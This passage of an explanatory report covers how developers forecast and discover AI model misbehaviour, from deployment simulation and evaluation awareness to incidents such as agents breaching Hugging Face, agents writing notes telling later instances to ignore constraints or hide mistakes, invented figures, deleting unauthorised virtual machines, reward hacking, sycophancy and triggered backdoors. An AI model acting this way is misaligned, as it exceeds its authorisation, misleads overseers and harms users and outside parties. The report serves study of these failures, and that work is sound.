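The researchers measured errors as ratios. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both count as an error of 1.5 times. The median error was 1.5 times across all the forecasts, which covered 20 behaviours for each of the three releases after GPT-5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who repeated the old rates would probably have got a high correlation too, because some behaviours are always hundreds of times more common than others.

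Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is more useful to a developer. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that both deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

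The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right every time. But three of the five concern extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. The simulation had little to go on either. In a sample of 200,000 answers, its forecast that extremism would rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 would correspond to one flagged answer becoming two. (The published rates include a small adjustment for low counts.)

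The size of a change is harder to predict than its direction. For GPT-5.1, the simulation suggested that harassment would rise by 40%, and it rose by 120%. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were similarly uneven:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
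| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning rejects | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation scored slightly worse on average than assuming that nothing changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the researchers had predicted that it would do better overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true, and three behaviours had the largest effect on the average. The simulation gained a lot on misstated tool results, lost about as much on rejected facts, and lost more on calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost level.

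Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the behaviours that mattered, those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate than the old rate for eight of these 11 behaviours, compared with three of the nine that changed less. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviours belong to that group. Still, a false alarm about a behaviour that stays the same may do less harm than a missed increase.

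The researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4, and only the first could have informed OpenAI's decision to release the model. They registered it on 6 March 2026, before release, and it did not clearly beat either the old rates or the Challenging Prompts. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The second set was therefore blind to the outcomes, but the software that produced it did not exist when OpenAI made its decision.

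After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. With the corrections, the simulation did better than forecasts from Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours, down from eight. The remaining advantage is only just significant by the usual standard, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections late.

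### The calculator that looked like a search

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. A user might trust the answer more because the model appeared to have looked it up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers intended.

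Calculator hacking was the one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. When the researchers later ran their auditor on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behaviour, even though the old conversations contained no examples to copy. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it is weak evidence about whether the auditor would find something subtle.

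The simulation was badly wrong about the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, when the rate actually rose.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own real conversations. This splits each error into two factors:

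$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{simulation on new prompts}} \times \frac{\text{simulation on new prompts}}{\text{real rate}}.$$

The first factor shows the effect of using old prompts. The second compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so apart from sampling noise, any gap must come from differences between the test environment and the real service. Old prompts alone never caused an error of more than about 2.5 times, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking.

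The researchers suspect that the main problem was using different software to generate answers from the software that serves ChatGPT. Tools also make prediction harder because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of the web. Browser misuse seems especially likely to change if the browser changes.

OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can make a test environment more realistic but can't control what people type. Its later results partly support this. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 traffic. The simulation was off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

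Improving the simulation software, however, can make earlier forecasts hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts from an earlier version and warned that they were experimental and sometimes had significant biases. By the time GPT-5.6 was released, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check those forecasts against real traffic. To build a track record, a developer has to keep the method fixed long enough to compare its forecasts with behaviour after release.

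For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared two models in simulation rather than comparing a simulation with real traffic. The ratio between the models' rates of a behaviour is still correct if the test environment halves both rates, but not if it affects the two models differently. OpenAI reported only two statistically significant changes in disallowed content, a 40% increase in sexual content and a decrease of roughly 40% in harmful mental health responses. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours could have appeared to change.

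OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol simulation. The behaviour may have gone, or the new software may not reproduce the browser tool faithfully enough to trigger it.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more trials will give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests, rather than how often it will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each full conversation and asked whether it was real or a test. They also had a grader check the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for metagaming, any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

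| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against developers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a software test | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

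Unlike the conventional tests, the simulated conversations look like real ones to GPT-5.2. The model often identified tests by obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test, and recognition may not change what it does. GPT-5.2 identified almost every competition problem as a test question but rarely reasoned about its graders while solving one, and it would presumably try to answer correctly whether or not it recognised the test. The scheming tests are more worrying because graders often judged from the model's reasoning that thoughts about the test had influenced its decisions. But graders cannot establish from the reasoning what the model would have done without those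 thoughts, and a model can also react to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning it.

The comparison also omits an important alternative, other prompts taken from real traffic. OpenAI draws many of its tests from real traffic, including the Challenging Prompts, and says that models don't have the same tendency to recognise these as tests. The measurements therefore show an advantage over artificial tests, but other prompts from real use may have the same advantage. Igor Ivanov, an independent researcher, says that he has made tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from real traffic, so a targeted test need not be recognisable.

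GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. A candidate model has to continue conversations containing an older model's answers, and a difference in style could give it another clue that it is being tested.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep the test the same. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing activation patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The share of test answers in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on which patterns they suppressed. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

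This suggests that the original score of 0% was too good. How much too good is unclear, because a model may also use its sense that something is suspicious to notice a harmful request, so suppressing that sense could itself cause misbehaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also concludes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

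### Imitating the tools an agent uses

An agent's task is much harder to replay than a chat because it may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real services would be dangerous, since it might delete data or leak a password.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. When the candidate model runs a command, the imitator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. It has four aids:

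- the record of the original conversation, so that it can return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the computer code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- permission to read from outside services but not to change anything

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model compared real and simulated versions of the same work and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

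These results depend on the judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the new model itself as the judge, and it picked the simulated version as the real one in only 42% of pairs. A simulation that was good enough for one generation of models may need further work for the next.

The GPT-5.6 simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

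OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that the highest rate in the company's chart, about 0.25%, is a share of real coding tasks. At that rate, an employee who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would run into the problem about once every 20 working days.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 39 between counts of this size, but there are two reasons to doubt that Astra misbehaves half as often.

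Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI had found a close match between real and simulated conversations for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but that did not hold here. When the company excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness in its written reasoning does not explain the difference. OpenAI says the judge's 42.6% error rate is a better guide to realism than the 9.6%, because several models produced the original traffic. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so its errors don't show what Astra can detect.

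The monitor also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the missing flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This matters less for very destructive actions, which are usually visible without the reasoning. Transformer describes the combination of greater awareness and less revealing reasoning as worrying.

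The system card also describes tests of Astra by Apollo Research, an outside tester. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

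The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the opposite worry, that its test might make the model look worse than it is. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

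### Can outsiders repeat the method?

Deployment simulation needs recent private conversations, so only OpenAI can run it on ChatGPT traffic and check the forecasts afterwards. To see what outside auditors could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

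Estimates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but too rough to show whether a behaviour has become 50% more common.

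Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world one, although the people who wrote them had never used a model that did this. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could therefore distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but might not distinguish it from one that occurs once in 10,000.

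Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. They also give an average error of 3.6 times for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include those six. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they averaged in different ways. The forecasts for the six behaviours were probably poor because WildChat contains little agent-like work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

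WildChat is publicly available, so it also allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automatic tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical.

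The agreement could mean that everyday answers reveal how a model will act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, produced nearly the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

### What past conversations cannot show

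A simulation built from past conversations can only include existing uses, so it will miss requests that depend on a new tool released with the model. The GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Traffic also changes from week to week, even without a new model. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

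The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, programs that connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history. People may well prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, where some of the tracked behaviours are probably more common.

Several of the measurements depend on the model writing down its reasoning honestly. For example, the grader for what OpenAI calls "fabricated facts" counts a false statement only if the model's reasoning indicates that the model knows it is false. If a later model makes the same false statement but no longer writes down its doubts, the measured rate falls even though users are no better off. Outside auditors usually can't see the reasoning. In the WildChat study, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times when the reasoning was hidden from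 the grader, a difference that could be due to chance.

After GPT-5.4's release, the auditor searched about 700,000 real conversations for unknown failures and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that no such behaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the auditor always recognises a new behaviour that appears at least ten times. Nobody has tested that assumption on a range of unfamiliar failures.

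Samples are usually smaller before release, and OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest combining deployment simulation with methods such as importance sampling, which can estimate how often very rare failures occur. They also suggest continuing to use tests that deliberately provoke the model.

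## Why do models still surprise their developers?

A failure common enough to show up in a few dozen trials can still surprise a developer. The developer may not have tested for it, or the fault may lie outside the model they tested.

### GPT-4o starts to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

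OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. Staff scored it on questions about mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts who knew the company's rules for model behaviour spent a lot of time talking to it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how much they used it.

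Before OpenAI launched the new version, its scores generally looked good and users seemed to like it. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The company gave the good results more weight than the experts' vague unease and launched the version.

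More trials of the same tests would not have changed this decision. A test for sycophancy could have been quite small. If the old version endorsed an obviously bad plan in 10% of trials and the new one in 25%, about 100 trials of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The A/B test was a poor check on the update because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to give answers that users like will tend to get good ratings, whether or not the answers are good for them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

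OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Testing changes separately cannot reveal an effect that depends on their combination, and ten changes can be combined in more than 1,000 ways. OpenAI tested the combined model, but with the same tests, which did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

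After watching user feedback and other signals for two days, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its launch tests, planned trial periods with volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It also decided that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

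The new sycophancy test only covers a failure that OpenAI now knows about. The rule on blocking launches may help more with the next unknown failure, since the experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had. But experts may well feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not say how often that happens.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training can also have side effects that surprise developers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for coding help with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.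 On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, so further training on code was not enough to produce them. A model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not produce them either. The misaligned answers seem to arise because the assistant in the training examples deceives its user.

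In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model.

OpenAI researchers later looked for an explanation inside the model. According to OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), they found internal features linked to toxic outputs, which they call harmful personas, and developed ways to detect and reverse them. If this explanation is right, training on deceptive code makes the model more likely to write as a deceptive character in general. It would also explain the result with the security class, because there the assistant does what the user wants.

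In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict these differences from the original model's activations as it read each question, before the narrow training. They also found that the training shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which fits one general change.

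The researchers also tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong examples. Adjusting the schedule may therefore not prevent the problem, though a developer might get some warning of which questions to test. To get that warning, the developer has to know that narrow training can have broad effects, which was the surprising finding in 2025.

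### Faults in the software around the model

A model can also get worse for users while its parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, a router sent some requests to the wrong servers | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
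| From 25 August, some servers had a wrong setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| From late August, a change exposed a fault in the selection of tokens | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The third fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which it should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Changes in batch size usually cause only tiny rounding differences, but here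 they sometimes gave completely wrong results.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and had tried changes on small groups first. It says that these tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Faults are also harder to detect when they affect few requests. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If it lowered the success rate on those requests from 70% to 40%, the average across all requests would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. A tester would need roughly 570,000 trials before the change and another 570,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

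On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. With the same invented success rates, the average would then fall by 4.8 points, and about 1,500 trials before and after would be enough to detect the drop. This assumes the test requests pass through the faulty router. If the developer tests on separate servers, no number of trials will reveal the fault.

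The average also doesn't show that the fault affected some people much more than others. Once the router had sent a user's request to the wrong type of server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to one of these servers. Because the effects were so uneven, the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

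The complaints that led to the discovery began in early August, when Anthropic could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough that it opened an investigation. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty token selection with an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

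*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to learn from users. A reasoning model reads real conversations, looks for signs in a user's response that the previous answer was wrong, and tries to identify the problem. This should work well for garbled code, which annoys users. It seems less suited to sycophancy, since many users may be happy with a flattering answer.

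### The Hugging Face breach

While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release, though agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. But they left messages for each other in a shared software store and reached the internet through it. They searched outside services for answers, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and limited private data.

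METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. They published their report on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its account.

Two features of the test seem to have contributed. The breach mostly involved tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The agents also misunderstood the grading. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but some concluded from a public description of the test that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of further intrusion could not have improved their scores.

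OpenAI had some warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the software store, which also erased the messages. The people leading this response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. A security alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

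The tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during this test, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The company says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. These claims are plausible, but they come from tests on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, and for the investigation it had improved its monitors specifically to catch this kind of behaviour.

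OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during all training and evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe cases, staff are expected to pause the training or evaluation if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

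### Six smaller cases

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six further reports of misaligned behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes each one, and *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, adds dates and rates.

| What happened | When or how often |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra model wrote notes telling its later instances to ignore their usual constraints | 27 notes; occurred on 18 July, found on 9 August |
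| GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its later instances to hide mistakes | 2.15% of monitored notes in training |
| A model used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find some income data and invented the figures | 15 May, found ten days later |
| A model uploaded a file to a public service so that it would have a web page to cite | Several times, first in October 2025 |
| Agents in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store | No rate given |
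| Agents working on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files and shared them through a public website | No rate given |

The notes in the first two cases were summaries that an agent writes during a long task so that a later instance can continue the work. One bad sentence in a summary can therefore affect everything that follows. In one example, an agent that could not find historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

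OpenAI detected notes about hiding mistakes in 0.27% of summaries during the training of GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures depend on what the monitor could recognise. At the GPT-5.6 Sol rate, a random sample of 140 summaries has about a 95% chance of containing at least one such note, so a tester who knows to look for this behaviour can find it easily.

The spreadsheet case had a more ordinary cause, a faulty set-up of the agents' file system. OpenAI fixed the set-up and later turned off live internet access during training.

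### Why trials of single answers miss this

In a single-answer test, the tester chooses the prompt and the model samples one response. When testing an agent, the tester chooses only the first prompt. Later prompts also contain the results of the agent's actions, and possibly messages from other agents, so they depend on what happens during the run.

Agents that share messages can succeed at a task that none of them would be likely to complete alone. Suppose a break-in requires four separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one in 100 million chance of making all four. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 100,000. If the 1,000 agents pool their discoveries, the chance that the group has all four is over 99.9%. Testing one agent at a time would give the same probabilities in both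 cases, because the model is the same.

Messages from other agents also change what an agent does. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it continued. A test of the first agent alone might have counted the pause as good behaviour. Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part, so the effect of such messages varies.

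Communication also undermines the statistics. OpenAI acknowledges, according to Mediafax, that it can invalidate the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. If the outcomes of $n$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they contain as much information about the behaviour rate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 10.

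To measure how often a group of agents does something harmful, a tester has to count each run of the whole group as one trial. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of harm is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no harmful outcome. With 1,000 agents in each group, that means 300,000 agent sessions. A failure during testing can also harm people outside the test, as happened to Hugging Face.

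### The model that OpenAI held back

Internal tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from late September that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done.

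Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

The release of GPT-6.2 is weak evidence that OpenAI had solved the problems for which it held back GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the problems with GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers this behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so the two models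 may behave differently in real use despite their similar scores.

The tests of GPT-6.1 may have prevented a good deal of harm, or they may have produced a false alarm. Nobody can tell which from real use, because the model was never released to the public.

### Which surprises become public

All of these cases are known because somebody published them. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said its six reports describe individual instances, are not a complete list and should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

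Correct predictions are much less likely to make the news than wrong ones, because a company has little reason to announce that an update behaved as expected. Suppose one developer makes 10,000 predictions about its models and another makes 100, and each gets ten wrong. If both publish only their mistakes, the public sees ten surprises from each, although the second developer's error rate is a hundred times as high. Some successes are published. For example, OpenAI researchers found that old public conversations roughly predict how often the company's models misbehave in ChatGPT.

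Other surprises stay hidden because a company does not disclose them. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Its new disclosure framework, a response to the wiki case, is voluntary.

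The published cases probably also include too many failures that are easy to see, because people can only publish failures that someone has noticed. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. The 27 notes by the unreleased Astra model went unnoticed for three weeks, even though OpenAI was monitoring much of the model's training.

Unreported successes make developers look worse at prediction than they are, while hidden and undetected failures make them look better. The cases do not show which effect is larger. Estimating how often developers are surprised would require a list of predictions registered before release, with the outcome of each. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 come closest, but they cover only the 20 behaviours its researchers already knew to count.

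## Who is answerable for an output nobody predicted?

When a language model's answer harms someone, often nobody at the company that developed it wrote, read or expected that sentence. This is a limited defence, because the developer may have measured how often the model produces sentences of that kind, or could have done so cheaply. A car maker doesn't know which driver's brakes will fail, but if one set in 10,000 failed in its tests, it can hardly call the resulting accidents unforeseeable.

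Liability for an output depends on the kind of harm, what the developer could have done about it, and the area of law, so knowing how often a model produces the output is not enough to determine who is liable. Courts have decided only a few cases about language models, and several of the rulings come from an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's claims are true.

### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs

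Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage by that failure. Foreseeability matters for both the duty and the link to the damage, and courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on an older Florida rule that a duty arises when an activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others. The defendant must also be able to control the risk.

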